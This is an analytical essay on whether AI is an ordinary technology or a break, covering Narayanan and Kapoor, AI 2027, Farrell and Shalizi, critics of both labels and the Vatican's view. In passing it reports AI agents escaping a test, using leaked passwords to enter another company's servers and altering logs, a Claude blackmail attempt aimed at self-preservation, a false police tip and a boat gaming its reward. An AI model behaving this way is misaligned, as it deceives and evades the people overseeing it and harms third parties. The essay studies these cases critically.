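Limited rights would have made little difference. Haiku 4.5 is not the kind of system Salib and Goldstein have in mind, and it apparently had no goal that conflicted with anyone's and could have been bargained over. If it had owned property, the city could in theory have claimed compensation from it, but it isn't clear whether the owner would be the single run of the program that night, the model, or every copy of it. *Against Coercion* leaves this question to public debate. If the AI paid instead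 of Anthropic, the company would also have less reason to supervise it.

The police complained most about the delay, but none of these classifications sets a deadline for a company to find out what its models have done. A regulator would have to set one. California's 15-day rule covers only critical safety incidents, which this probably was not. The case would also have been harder if an investigator had believed the tip and questioned an innocent person. That person could have shown real harm, and a court would have had to divide the blame between Anthropic and the investigator.

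### Where familiar legal tools run out

A lawyer can accept that AI is a break in how people relate to technology without concluding that the law must change much. A court can treat a chatbot as a product even if its users treat it as a friend, just as a divorce court can treat a couple's dog as property. Ayres and Balkin describe technology as a relationship between groups of people. On that view, a company remains responsible however its customers feel about the machine.

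The conceptual break also causes fewer problems in law than in philosophy, because lawyers define categories for particular purposes. In admiralty law, a claimant can sue a ship, and the court can seize and sell it to pay the debt, though nobody thinks the ship has a mind. A court could treat AI as a product in an injury claim and as an agent in a contract dispute, even if Rees is right that AI is neither human nor machine in the old sense.

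A lawyer can also accept much of the practical break. Courts already deal with employees who disobey and animals that attack without warning, and their methods could also apply to an AI that acts unpredictably or pursues a goal nobody gave it, provided there is a person who can obey an order or property that a court can seize. A court order would have no effect on a copy of a model that pays for its own servers and that nobody can find. Salib and Goldstein expect that laws that hold humans accountable will fail once AI can operate without human oversight. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself. It cites an earlier prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them credibly safe, and says the prediction has not come true.

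## Objections to the contrast itself

Courts can rule on AI without deciding what it is. Some scholars think people in the larger debate should not have to decide either, because the choice between an ordinary technology and a break is badly posed. They argue that both sides compare AI with the wrong things, that every large technology was a break, or that both labels serve somebody's interests.

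### Libraries, markets and language models

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) likens AI to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies rather than to electricity or a superhuman agent. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who co-wrote the paper, explains what makes a technology cultural in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). People pass every technology on to the next generation, but a cultural technology, such as writing or printing, changes how they pass things on. A social technology reorganises relations among large numbers of people.

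Prices, for example, summarise what thousands of people know. A manufacturer who buys tin doesn't need to know that a mine has closed, because the higher price is reason enough to use less. Such a summary is "lossy", meaning that it leaves out most of the detail and nobody can recover it from the summary. A language model is also a lossy summary, of a vast body of text. Farrell and colleagues say that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

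Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Large models owe their abilities to records that people made and to people's judgements of their output.
2. They summarise, reorganise and reconstruct this material.
3. Intelligent agents do something else. They perceive and act on a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals.
4. Large models therefore belong with libraries and markets, and making them bigger will not turn them into agents.

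If this is right, the important questions are what AI's summaries leave out and who gains from the omissions. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) gives a nineteenth-century example. Merchants in Chicago sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain for it to reach a higher grade. Farmers believed they were losing money but found it hard to explain how. AI could cause similar disputes. An official who uses a language model to summarise public comments on a proposed rule will learn the common complaints, but may miss an unusual comment about a new problem.

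This account supports using familiar kinds of law, but it suggests modeling them on how societies dealt with print and markets more than on safety codes for electrical wiring. Societies dealt with print through editors, peer review and libel law, and with markets through deposit insurance and securities regulators.

### Agents that act over many steps

The second premise relies partly on Gopnik's research with children. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base. Most children chose the teapot, but the models of the time chose it less often. The paper concluded that models can imitate but are not innovators. More recently, the John Templeton Foundation quoted Gopnik as saying that four-year-olds are "incredibly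 good" at thinking of something new and that large models are "terrible" at it.

That is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for fluids. Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, reply with a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence is the living ability to think, while intellect is the stock of knowledge that intelligent people have stored in writing. A mathematician often gets a new idea by combining insights stored far apart. An agent can do the same, and can use a proof-checking program to find out which combinations work. This plausibly describes what the agents did, but it also describes a good deal of human mathematics. If recombining old ideas is enough to solve a problem no one else could solve, we can no longer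 infer much about what AI can't do from calling it imitation.

The first premise has also weakened, because developers now train models on results as well as text. Shalizi describes a language model as a probability distribution over text, from which the model samples a likely continuation of a prompt. Training with rewards changes that distribution. In the ideal case, one common method multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the reward and *β* sets how close the model must stay to the original distribution, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, a correct proof earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, and *β* is 0.05. The multiplier for a correct proof is e^20, or about 485 million, so the trained model would find a correct proof more than 99 percent of the time.

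Real training falls short of this ideal, but the example shows how a model can learn to do reliably what human writing would almost never lead it to do. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that developers can deliberately depart from the distribution of the training text, and he expects the possibilities to be huge. The method needs a starting point, since it can only strengthen answers that the model already had some chance of giving. Programs that play games need less of a starting point. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a famous move by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. AlphaGo had learned the move by playing against itself, and estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it.

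The third premise is the weakest. Shalizi wrote in 2025 that language models lack goals even in the sense that a thermostat has one, and compared the fear of them to nightmares about library card catalogues running wild. A thermostat has a goal in the sense that it keeps acting until the room reaches the set temperature. An agent that tries one way into a computer system, reads the error message and tries another until it gets in has a goal in at least that sense. Some agents also make plans and keep notes about the people they deal with, so they are "not frozen", as Underwood writes in *The marionette theater of AI*.

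Shalizi and Farrell have adapted the account to such agents. Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, explains that an ordinary program, called a harness, carries out the model's instructions and reports the results, which the model uses in its next steps. The model decides what to do partly by playing a role, much as an oral poet improvises from stock characters and situations. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent apparently paused after recognising what it was part of. It rejoined when another agent sent it the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline, a cue that would fit the plot of a thriller. Similarly, Anthropic traced a blackmail attempt by a version of Claude to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

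Role play probably explains some misbehaviour, so developers can work on the stories in the training data. But it cannot explain all of it. In OpenAI's racing game experiment, the system steering the boat was not trained on stories, and it went in circles because that earned points.

In 2025 the cultural-technology argument was that large models are not agents, so people should stop worrying about agents. By late 2026 Shalizi and Farrell were explaining what agents are made of and how they "go bad". This is a larger concession than it may appear, because an agent made entirely of human culture could still escape human control. The cultural-technology account is therefore now compatible with a practical break.

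### Writing, electricity and the word "break"

Another objection is that AI is a break, but so was electricity. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell builds on a 2010 essay by Shalizi, who wrote that the industrial revolution was the Singularity, the moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition. Farrell treats mechanisation, electrification, computers and AI as stages of one long transformation that neither "normal" nor "abnormal" describes well. He thinks new technologies spread slowly because people first have to fight over who will benefit.

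In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, Guest (2026) traces the continuity further back by using "AI" for any relationship in which a device appears to do human mental work. Her definition includes the abacus and the alarm clock, which replaced people paid to wake workers by tapping on their windows. AI could hardly be a break in this sense, but the definition is too broad to settle the dispute. It covers both an alarm clock and an agent that hacks a company, and people who expect a practical break are worried about the difference between them.

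A better test is whether earlier technologies were breaks in the same senses as AI. Writing was a relational break because it let people learn what someone thought from an object, when before they could learn it only from a person. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words seem intelligent but always give the same answer when questioned.

Writing also changed people's concepts. In the 1930s Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia who could not read but could perform epics lasting many hours. One singer said he could repeat a song word for word after hearing it once, but the recordings show that he changed it. Lord concluded that the singers had no notion of a fixed text that a performance could match. The idea of misquotation, for example, depends heavily on writing.

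Electricity had less effect on people's relation to machines, since people soon stopped noticing the wiring. But for a time it unsettled the distinction between the living and the dead. Luigi Galvani made the legs of dead frogs twitch in the 1780s. In 1803 his nephew Giovanni Aldini applied a current to the body of a hanged murderer in London, and the jaw quivered and one eye opened. Some onlookers thought the man was coming back to life. Physiologists eventually learned that nerves carry electrical signals, and the distinction between living and dead survived in a revised form. The distinction between human and machine, which Rees thinks AI has undone, might survive in the same way.

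| | Practical break | Relational break | Conceptual break |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing** | No; a text does nothing until someone uses it | Yes; people could consult a thing in place of a person | Yes; people came to think of texts as fixed |
| **Electricity** | No; a current has no aims | Hardly; it became part of the background | For a time; it blurred the line between living and dead |
| **AI** | Disputed | Partly; the thing that people consult now answers | Disputed |

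The comparison shows that relational and conceptual breaks have happened before and societies adapted to them. It also makes the ordinary-technology view less comforting. If electrification was part of an upheaval that has lasted two centuries, then likening AI to electricity doesn't imply a quiet transition, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it does.

The practical break has no precedent in writing or electricity. Farrell would look for one in markets and bureaucracies, which people built but often cannot control. These systems expand and do unintended harm, but they can do so only through people. A government that orders a massacre needs clerks to draw up the lists and soldiers to carry out the order, and some of them may refuse. The break view is therefore left with the narrower claim that AI is the first technology that could, without people's cooperation, carry out a long and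 complicated course of action that nobody chose. This claim may be false, but the history of earlier technologies is not enough to refute it.

### Who gains from each label

Audrey Watters (2026), who writes about education technology, objects to the word "normal" on political grounds. In her November talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, she says the word places AI in a story in which science and technology always move towards progress and people can only surrender. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor described some AI as "snake oil" in their 2024 book, and suggests that the fraud may have become normal.

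Watters draws on *Forces of Production*, in which the historian David Noble studied how American factories automated their machine tools after the Second World War. In one method, a skilled machinist made a part by hand while the machine recorded the movements to repeat later. In the other, numerical control, engineers in an office wrote the instructions. Noble argued that numerical control was chosen partly because the Air Force paid for it and managers wanted to take control of the work away from the shop floor, although the choice later looked like the natural course of progress.

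Noble's history is a good reason to distrust talk of inevitability, but Narayanan and Kapoor distrust it too. In a passage that Farrell quotes, they call the rejection of technological determinism, the idea that technology determines what happens to society, a core premise of their essay. Watters's criticism therefore applies to the word more than to their argument. She has a better case about emphasis, because they write mostly about how institutions will adopt AI and how long it will take, which is little help to a teacher who wants to know whether a school should adopt it at all. Watters also says that AI still doesn't work as advertised. That is difficult to defend as a general claim after the mathematical proofs of 2026, but her political argument doesn't depend on it.

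Critics also object to the language of the break view. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, analysed 31 texts about AI, most of them published in the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by people who feared catastrophe, five by critics of both, and three presented several views. The researchers argue that describing AI as an agent hides the people who build it and makes it unclear who should answer for its mistakes. When a sexist program rejects a woman's job application, the people who wrote the program and those who chose to use it are exercising power over her. Talk of unprecedented, rapid change also reduces politics to reacting, since voters can only respond to a technology whose direction seems already fixed.

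Much of their technical evidence that AI cannot act as an agent concerns GPT-4 and similar models, and later systems have made it outdated. They also studied texts rather than readers, so they can show what prominent people wrote but not how it affected anyone's vote. Their point about responsibility still holds, even if AI can act as an agent. For example, Anthropic can admit that its model sent a false tip to the police and still take responsibility for running the test. The language of catastrophe also doesn't always discourage political action, since many who use it are campaigning for new laws.

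Sinha extends the criticism to particular words. John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" for a funding proposal in 1955, largely to set his project apart from the rival field of cybernetics, and people have compared computers with human minds ever since. According to Sinha, a model performs the same operation whether its answer is true or false, but "hallucination" suggests that it normally perceives the truth and has briefly lost touch with it. A judge who thinks of errors as rare lapses may be too lenient with a product that makes them regularly.

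Sinha is right that the word is misleading, but he goes too far in saying that a model has no concept of truth or falsehood. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that language models could often estimate whether their own answers were correct. He also criticizes phrases such as "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts", but the events are no less alarming without these metaphors. One can say plainly that a group of programs got past the barriers around a test, collected leaked passwords, used them to enter another company's servers and altered the logs. That description does make it easier to ask who set up the test.

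In *Being Nuclear* (2012), the historian Gabrielle Hecht studied which things and places people called "nuclear", and showed how far politics can decide whether something counts as exceptional. In the 1950s South Africa used its uranium production to claim a seat on the board of the new International Atomic Energy Agency. By the early 1970s the agency's inspection rules largely exempted uranium mines and ore, which suited producers who wanted to sell uranium like any other commodity. In 1995 an American government report listed no nuclear activities in Niger, Gabon or Namibia, although all three countries were mining uranium at the time. In 2003, when the American government made the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa part of its case for war, it treated the ore as nuclear again.

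These decisions affected miners. Uranium mines contain radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. Where the authorities didn't regard a mine as a nuclear workplace, often nobody measured how much radon the miners breathed. AI companies may likewise find it useful to present a model as world-changing to investors and as ordinary software to regulators.

But radon damaged the miners' lungs whatever anyone called the mine. If a label is useful to someone, that is a reason to check it, but it does not settle whether the label is true. Companies can profit from either label, so their interests give no reason to prefer one view to the other. Arguments about interests carry more weight when the dispute is over what to do. No experiment can show whether a school should use AI, so it matters who decides and who benefits.

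### Three assumptions about technology and society

Some of these disagreements come from different assumptions about technology in general. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (2020), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguished three such assumptions.

| Perspective | What it assumes | Who comes closest in the debate about AI |
|---|---|---|
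| Technology as an autonomous force | Technology develops by its own laws and determines what happens to society | Enthusiasts and pessimists who say that AI is coming whatever anyone does |
| Technology as a human construct | People shape technology by their interests and values, and could choose differently | Narayanan and Kapoor, Watters, Sinha, Garibay-Petersen and colleagues |
| Co-evolution | Technology and society change each other, some developments are hard to steer, and the effects include surprises | Farrell and colleagues, Mazlish, Rees |

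The autonomous-force perspective is technological determinism in its full form. Van de Poel finds it in the philosophers Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger, and in Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind. He adds that determinist beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If every government funds AI because it believes its rivals will, AI advances as fast as everyone expected.

The story in *AI 2027* branches when officials decide whether to slow down, and the outcome depends on their choice. People lose the ability to choose only later, if a misaligned AI takes power. *AI 2027* predicts this loss for one kind of system, so it doesn't belong with views that technology in general removes human choice.

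"Autonomous" has two meanings in this debate. Ellul called technology autonomous because society seemed unable to resist it, although no car or factory had aims of its own. An AI agent could be autonomous in the sense of acting by itself, even if its builders could easily have chosen not to build it. Critics who show that AI results from human choices refute determinism, but they do not show that AI will stay under control.

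Van de Poel prefers the co-evolution perspective but admits that it is hard to prove more accurate than the others. Almost any history fits the statement that technology and society influence each other. The perspective is more informative when it explains why some choices are difficult to make, which is largely because of social obstacles such as competition, sunk investment and existing institutions. Watters is right that people can refuse AI, but a school that refuses it does not stop other schools from using it, and a country that restricts it may fall behind a rival in trade or war.

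Choices can also bind people who had no part in them. In *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism*, Héder (2021) describes "lock-in", in which a small group of actors forces later generations onto a particular technological path. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a few companies' decisions can spread everywhere before most people have considered them. People who grow up afterwards could then hardly change the technology, even though it began as somebody's choice.

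## Whether the two views can be combined

Many readers had looked for a position halfway between Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and *AI 2027*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this is surprisingly hard to do because the two sides start from different assumptions about technology and society. People on both sides of the dispute, and some outside it, have proposed combinations anyway. They describe AI as ordinary for a time, in some domains or in some respects, and as a break otherwise.

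### Why the views might not mix

Spelled out, the argument in the guide has four steps.

1. Each view is an account of causes. On one account, better AI changes society only as fast as people and organisations adapt to it. On the other, sufficiently capable AI overcomes whatever would have slowed it down.
2. The two accounts can't both be true of the same AI at the same time.
3. People who hold a view draw their vocabulary, their predictions and their reading of the evidence from its account of causes, so these reinforce one another.
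4. Someone who takes a few predictions from each view may therefore be relying on both accounts at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that combining the two views may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are mistaken, they are more likely to be wrong about everything than slightly wrong.

A politician who combines the two views might promise that AI will cure most diseases within ten years and also assure voters that jobs will change slowly. The promise depends on AI getting past clinical trials, regulators and hospital budgets within that time, while the assurance depends on similar obstacles slowing its adoption in offices. There may be a reason for the difference, but the politician would have to give it.

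The two sides also differ in how they use scenarios. When their opponents asked what they expect the world to look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025. They decline to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045, which their opponents consider a defect. They think such scenarios make sense only within the other view, because human choices could still lead to very different futures. The two sides also use some of the same terms with different meanings. According to the guide, when Alexander discussed the limits of human forecasting, he based his argument on what evolution had fitted the brain to do, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had meant what trained people can do with their tools. On their definition, better AI also raises human performance.

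The argument applies best to how fast AI's effects come, which is the subject of both causal accounts. It applies less well to control because, according to the guide, the arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, so one set could fail without the other. The two passages can be reconciled because both sets share the premise that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. If that premise is false, a superintelligence might both remove the barriers to adoption and escape its controls, and the whole view would fail. But if monitoring and automatic stops are just harder to build than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they would be wrong about safety and could still be right about the economy.

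The other claims in each view are even less closely connected, so a reader can combine claims from both without contradiction. Whether existing law fits AI depends on what the law can do and what people value, as well as on any forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor write that common ground on policy matters more than agreement in beliefs, which assumes that people can agree on policy without sharing beliefs. Neither account of causes implies anything about whether a chatbot can be a friend, or whether language still distinguishes humans from everything else.

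Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that their essay may already offer a moderate position to readers who want one. They expect AI to have profound effects and think only people in Silicon Valley would call them sceptics. This describes their view fairly, but it does not help a reader who agrees with them about adoption and doubts what they say about control.

### Normal until strong AGI

One way to avoid the contradiction is to apply the two accounts to different periods. The teams' joint statement, published in Asterisk in November 2025, comes closest to this. It grew out of a July workshop at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

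The statement lists eleven agreements. Both teams expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing tests soon, possibly by 2027 or 2028. But no one on either team would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website as reliably as a human travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient flight but would not book one to London by mistake and then lie about it. Both teams think AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and that its spread through the economy is generally good. They oppose giving any current AI autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They also want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the industry.

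The argument for dividing the question by time starts from what happens when AI automates a task.

1. Before strong AGI, AI takes over particular tasks. The people who did them can usually move to others, and whatever AI can't yet do limits the overall pace.
2. Strong AGI would by definition learn new tasks at least as well as the best people, so it could take over the tasks they moved to as well.
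3. AI's effects therefore follow the pattern of earlier technologies until strong AGI arrives, and depart from it afterwards.

For example, a bank that automates its credit checks can move the staff who did them to handling complaints. If strong AGI handled complaints better too, and learned each new job faster than the staff could, this way of adapting would no longer work.

The two teams agree on less than this argument implies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI would not be normal if it were developed and deployed within the next decade, but they do not expect that to happen. They regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. On this view, developers cannot create it in a laboratory by building larger language models. They need feedback from real use, and their progress is limited by how quickly they can get it. If strong AGI came gradually in this way, the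 ordinary-technology view might remain useful throughout, although Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI is too distant to plan for. They expect that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs that people do better than the best AI.

"AI 2027" predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, and that this will more likely than not produce strong AGI within a decade. On this view, AI is normal now but will later stop being so. For Narayanan and Kapoor, strong AGI by 2035 would mean that their view of AI as a normal technology had failed or was no longer useful. This does not combine the two views, but it identifies an event that would count heavily against one of them, which is perhaps more valuable than a compromise.

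The forecasters are unsure when strong AGI will arrive. When they published the scenario, three of them gave median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031. Seven months later, each had moved their median two to four years later. Those estimates came before METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed.

The main weakness of assigning the two views to different periods is that people may not recognise the transition. In a footnote to the statement, the AI 2027 authors say that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, particularly if a long time passes between AI that matches top people in most jobs and AI that matches them in nearly all. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people won't necessarily know whether somebody has built AGI even after the fact, partly because the concept is imprecise.

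Some of the signs already conflict. According to the statement, AI before strong AGI will mostly function as a tool that cannot work alone for long periods, and in early 2029 it will probably still be unable to discover new science independently. Yet by late 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers and solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That year, AI assisted only about 6 percent of US work hours. The transition may have begun in what AI can do, but it has not begun in how most people work.

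Both teams hoped to develop measurements that would show early which future is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a system that warns when agents cross thresholds for large real-world effects. But they describe these thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for those effects. A warning can show that AI has become able to transform an industry, but people would still have to watch the industry to see whether it does.

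This matters because passing and applying a law takes years. A law proposed today would apply from the middle of 2033 if it took as long as the EU's rules for high-risk AI. Based on two of the three forecasters' 2025 estimates, the chance that strong AGI will exist by then is about half or more. A government that treated AI as normal until the transition was obvious could easily act too late.

### Normal for the economy, abnormal for risk

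Another proposal divides the question by domain. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the American journalist Derek Thompson (2026) calls Narayanan and Kapoor's essay one of the best and wisest pieces written about AI. He finds that the economy has behaved as one would expect from the essay. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose work AI had seemed likely to take over. Bubbles, monopolies and lost jobs are also normal for a new technology, as is a race between attack and defence like the one between lockpicks and locks.

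Thompson points out that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". If AI improved itself, it could quickly acquire dangerous abilities, and the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Thompson also argues that AI develops abilities its developers don't expect, including ones useful for cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks this makes AI unlike earlier general-purpose technologies and justifies extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing products.

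This combination depends on who has to adopt the technology before it has an effect. An employer who wants more output must find a suitable product, reorganise the work and satisfy regulators. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The barriers that slow AI in the economy therefore do not protect against misuse. They say their argument about misuse always depended instead on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more.

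They argue that this balance can favour defenders, citing tools that search software for security flaws. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download such tools, which for years have found far more flaws than an unaided person could. Defenders benefited more because they have deeper access to the systems they test, and the tools became a standard part of their work. Society thus moved from unaided to vastly superhuman searching without extraordinary government measures. Defenders also adapted to worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. At first, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Companies responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for people who report flaws, and nobody restricted access to the internet.

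A person who learned from a model how to make a pathogen would still have to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and develop practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan want to make these later steps harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also object that extraordinary intervention has drawbacks, which is a reason to prefer other policies but does not show that the risk is ordinary.

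The history of fuzzers is good evidence that a superhuman tool for finding flaws need not be a disaster, but it is weaker evidence about agents. A fuzzer can find a crash, but a person then needs considerable skill to turn that crash into a way of breaking in. An agent can find the flaw, work out how to exploit it and carry out the attack. The scarcity of skilled attackers has protected many systems, and AI may remove that protection.

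The proposal also overlooks that the two domains are connected, because defences spread by adoption, as other products do. Suppose attackers can use a new AI ability after one month, and a large software company uses it to repair its systems after two. A hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff takes 24 months. The company is exposed for one month and the hospital for 23. Evidence that institutions adopt AI slowly is reassuring about jobs, but it also suggests that the weakest institutions will be exposed to attack for longer.

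Kapoor and Narayanan see part of this problem. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and they do not expect a smooth transition by default. Institutions also get some defences without having to decide anything, such as automatic browser updates. But a hospital cannot replace a scanner overnight, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at the kind of coordination that would help.

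Thompson's division, which treats AI as normal for the economy and abnormal for risk, also has a weakness, because many things belong to both domains. He writes that he could understand a plan to treat AI as normal and let the chipmaker Nvidia export powerful chips to China, and also a plan to treat it as abnormal and keep products off the market if they are too dangerous. But a powerful chip is both an ordinary export and a means of building a dangerous model, so an official could not use the division to decide whether to allow the sale.

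The claim that AI is normal for the economy is also provisional. Thompson writes that AI that builds better AI could strain the economy as well as law and government, and he cites Jack Clark's estimate that there is a 60 percent chance of such AI arriving by 2028. If AI is normal for the economy only until such AI arrives, the two views apply to different periods rather than different domains, and people again have to recognise when the first period has ended.

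Finally, the word "risk" covers both people misusing AI and AI acting on aims that nobody gave it. When a criminal uses AI to attack a hospital, the AI is still a tool, however powerful. The practical break requires the second kind of risk. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply is about human attackers, and it applies to the second kind only if the defenders' own AI still does what they intend.

### A human product in a new situation

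The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* also grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. It still rejects the word "normal" because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Both claims can be true if AI is ordinary in one respect and new in another, and the Catholic Church has worked out a detailed position of this kind.

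The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, reports wide agreement that AI has opened a new phase in how people deal with technology. It says AI differs from many other human creations in two ways. People can train it on human creative work and have it generate new works, often faster and better than a person could. Developers also design it to make certain choices by itself and find solutions its programmers did not foresee. These abilities have led many people to reflect on what it means to be human.

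Yet the note describes AI as "a tool, not a person". It calls AI a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. Human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, emotions and relationships, whereas engineers define a machine's intelligence by the tasks it performs. On this account, only a human can be a moral agent, someone who chooses freely and accepts the consequences. People must therefore answer for AI at every stage, from designing a system to following its advice.

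Pope Leo XIV developed this position in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) of May 2026, and returned to it on 30 October in an address to a meeting of AI experts organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life. The address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), quotes the encyclical's statement that AI systems have no experience and no body, do not go through joy and pain, and do not know from within what love, work or responsibility mean. Leo said that the future of AI is not predetermined, because people develop it and can guide, change or refuse its uses. Giving AI rights or legal personality would risk obscuring human responsibility and would leave people who suffer harm facing a faceless entity.

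The combination rests on three claims.

1. AI is a human product without experience or conscience, so only people can be responsible for what it does.
2. It imitates the results of human thought so well that people have to reconsider what is distinctive about being human.
3. An instrument can raise a new question about humans without being anything more than an instrument.

The third claim is sound. Galileo's telescope was a tube with two lenses, but what people saw through it helped to change their idea of their place in the universe. That change did not depend on anyone deciding whether the telescope was a new kind of being. Similarly, a court can treat an AI system as an ordinary product while philosophers treat the same system as extraordinary.

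But the Vatican means something milder by "new" than a conceptual break. In its note, it describes the situation as new but responds with an old account of the person, which draws on Thomas Aquinas and treats body and soul as a unity. Rees, who thinks that AI has undone the distinction between human and machine, would presumably call this nostalgic. The note says that the distinction still holds and that careless language blurs it. The Vatican therefore takes seriously the break view's question about humans and machines but rejects Rees's answer.

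On relationships, the note is closer to the break view. It says some people have turned to AI for companionship or emotional bonds, and it does not dismiss this as a passing misunderstanding. It warns that children who get used to chatbots may come to treat teachers as mere dispensers of information. The note presents the break in relationships as already happening and as something people should resist, at least where AI replaces other people. AI that helps people form genuine connections with one another would be welcome.

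Much of this guidance does not depend on the theology. Someone who doubts that humans have souls can still agree that companies should answer for their products. The theology matters more for the first claim, that a machine could never have experience, because someone who thinks minds consist of the right kind of information processing will not accept it. Even if machines lack experience, Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights could still hold, because it rests on protecting humans. Leo's other objection, that victims would have nobody to hold to account, is a more direct reply to them.

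Control is the harder problem. According to the Vatican's note, AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them. The boat that went in circles to collect points fits this description only in a narrow sense, because its designers had assigned it the points as a goal but did not want it to go in circles. The note also acknowledges that people may become less able to keep AI serving human purposes as it learns more independently. Leo XIV likewise told the experts that a reliable system is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences people cannot adequately foresee or control, so he evidently thinks someone could build such a powerful system.

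So when the Church calls AI an instrument, it is assigning responsibility to people, not predicting that they will be able to control it. Engineers who build a dam carelessly are responsible for the flood even though nobody can stop the water once the dam has burst. The Church's account of responsibility would still hold after a practical break, and it gives no reason to think that one won't happen. Leo's proposals suggest that he does not rely on responsibility alone. He wants effective human control over decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and international institutions with shared standards and independent oversight.

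### Transformation and bottlenecks on separate axes

Narayanan and Kapoor have since proposed placing positions on a chart with two axes, so the two views are no longer opposite ends of a single line. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between an AI ability and its effects. The chart appears in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which also announces a non-profit research organisation called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab.

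Some people take AI's potential seriously but give little weight to the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues call this technological determinism and attribute it to many chief executives of AI companies, who predict a century of progress in a few years. Others know the bottlenecks well but treat existing professions and organisations as fixed and want AI to fit around them. STABL's founders say they take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously, and think too few others do.

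In medicine, for example, a determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. Someone at the bottom right replies that clinical trials, which take years, have always been a bigger obstacle than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but go on to ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

Much of this restates the original 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which already counted transformative technologies such as electricity as normal and so would have belonged at the top right from the beginning. The word "normal" made this hard to see. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how the word can suit a future that Narayanan described in an interview, in which company heads might leave most or all big decisions to AI. The four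 theses on which STABL's founders base their work do not use the word. They refer to a transformative general-purpose technology, a pace limited by human and organisational change, institutions that provide stability but need reform, and a range of defences of which alignment is only one.

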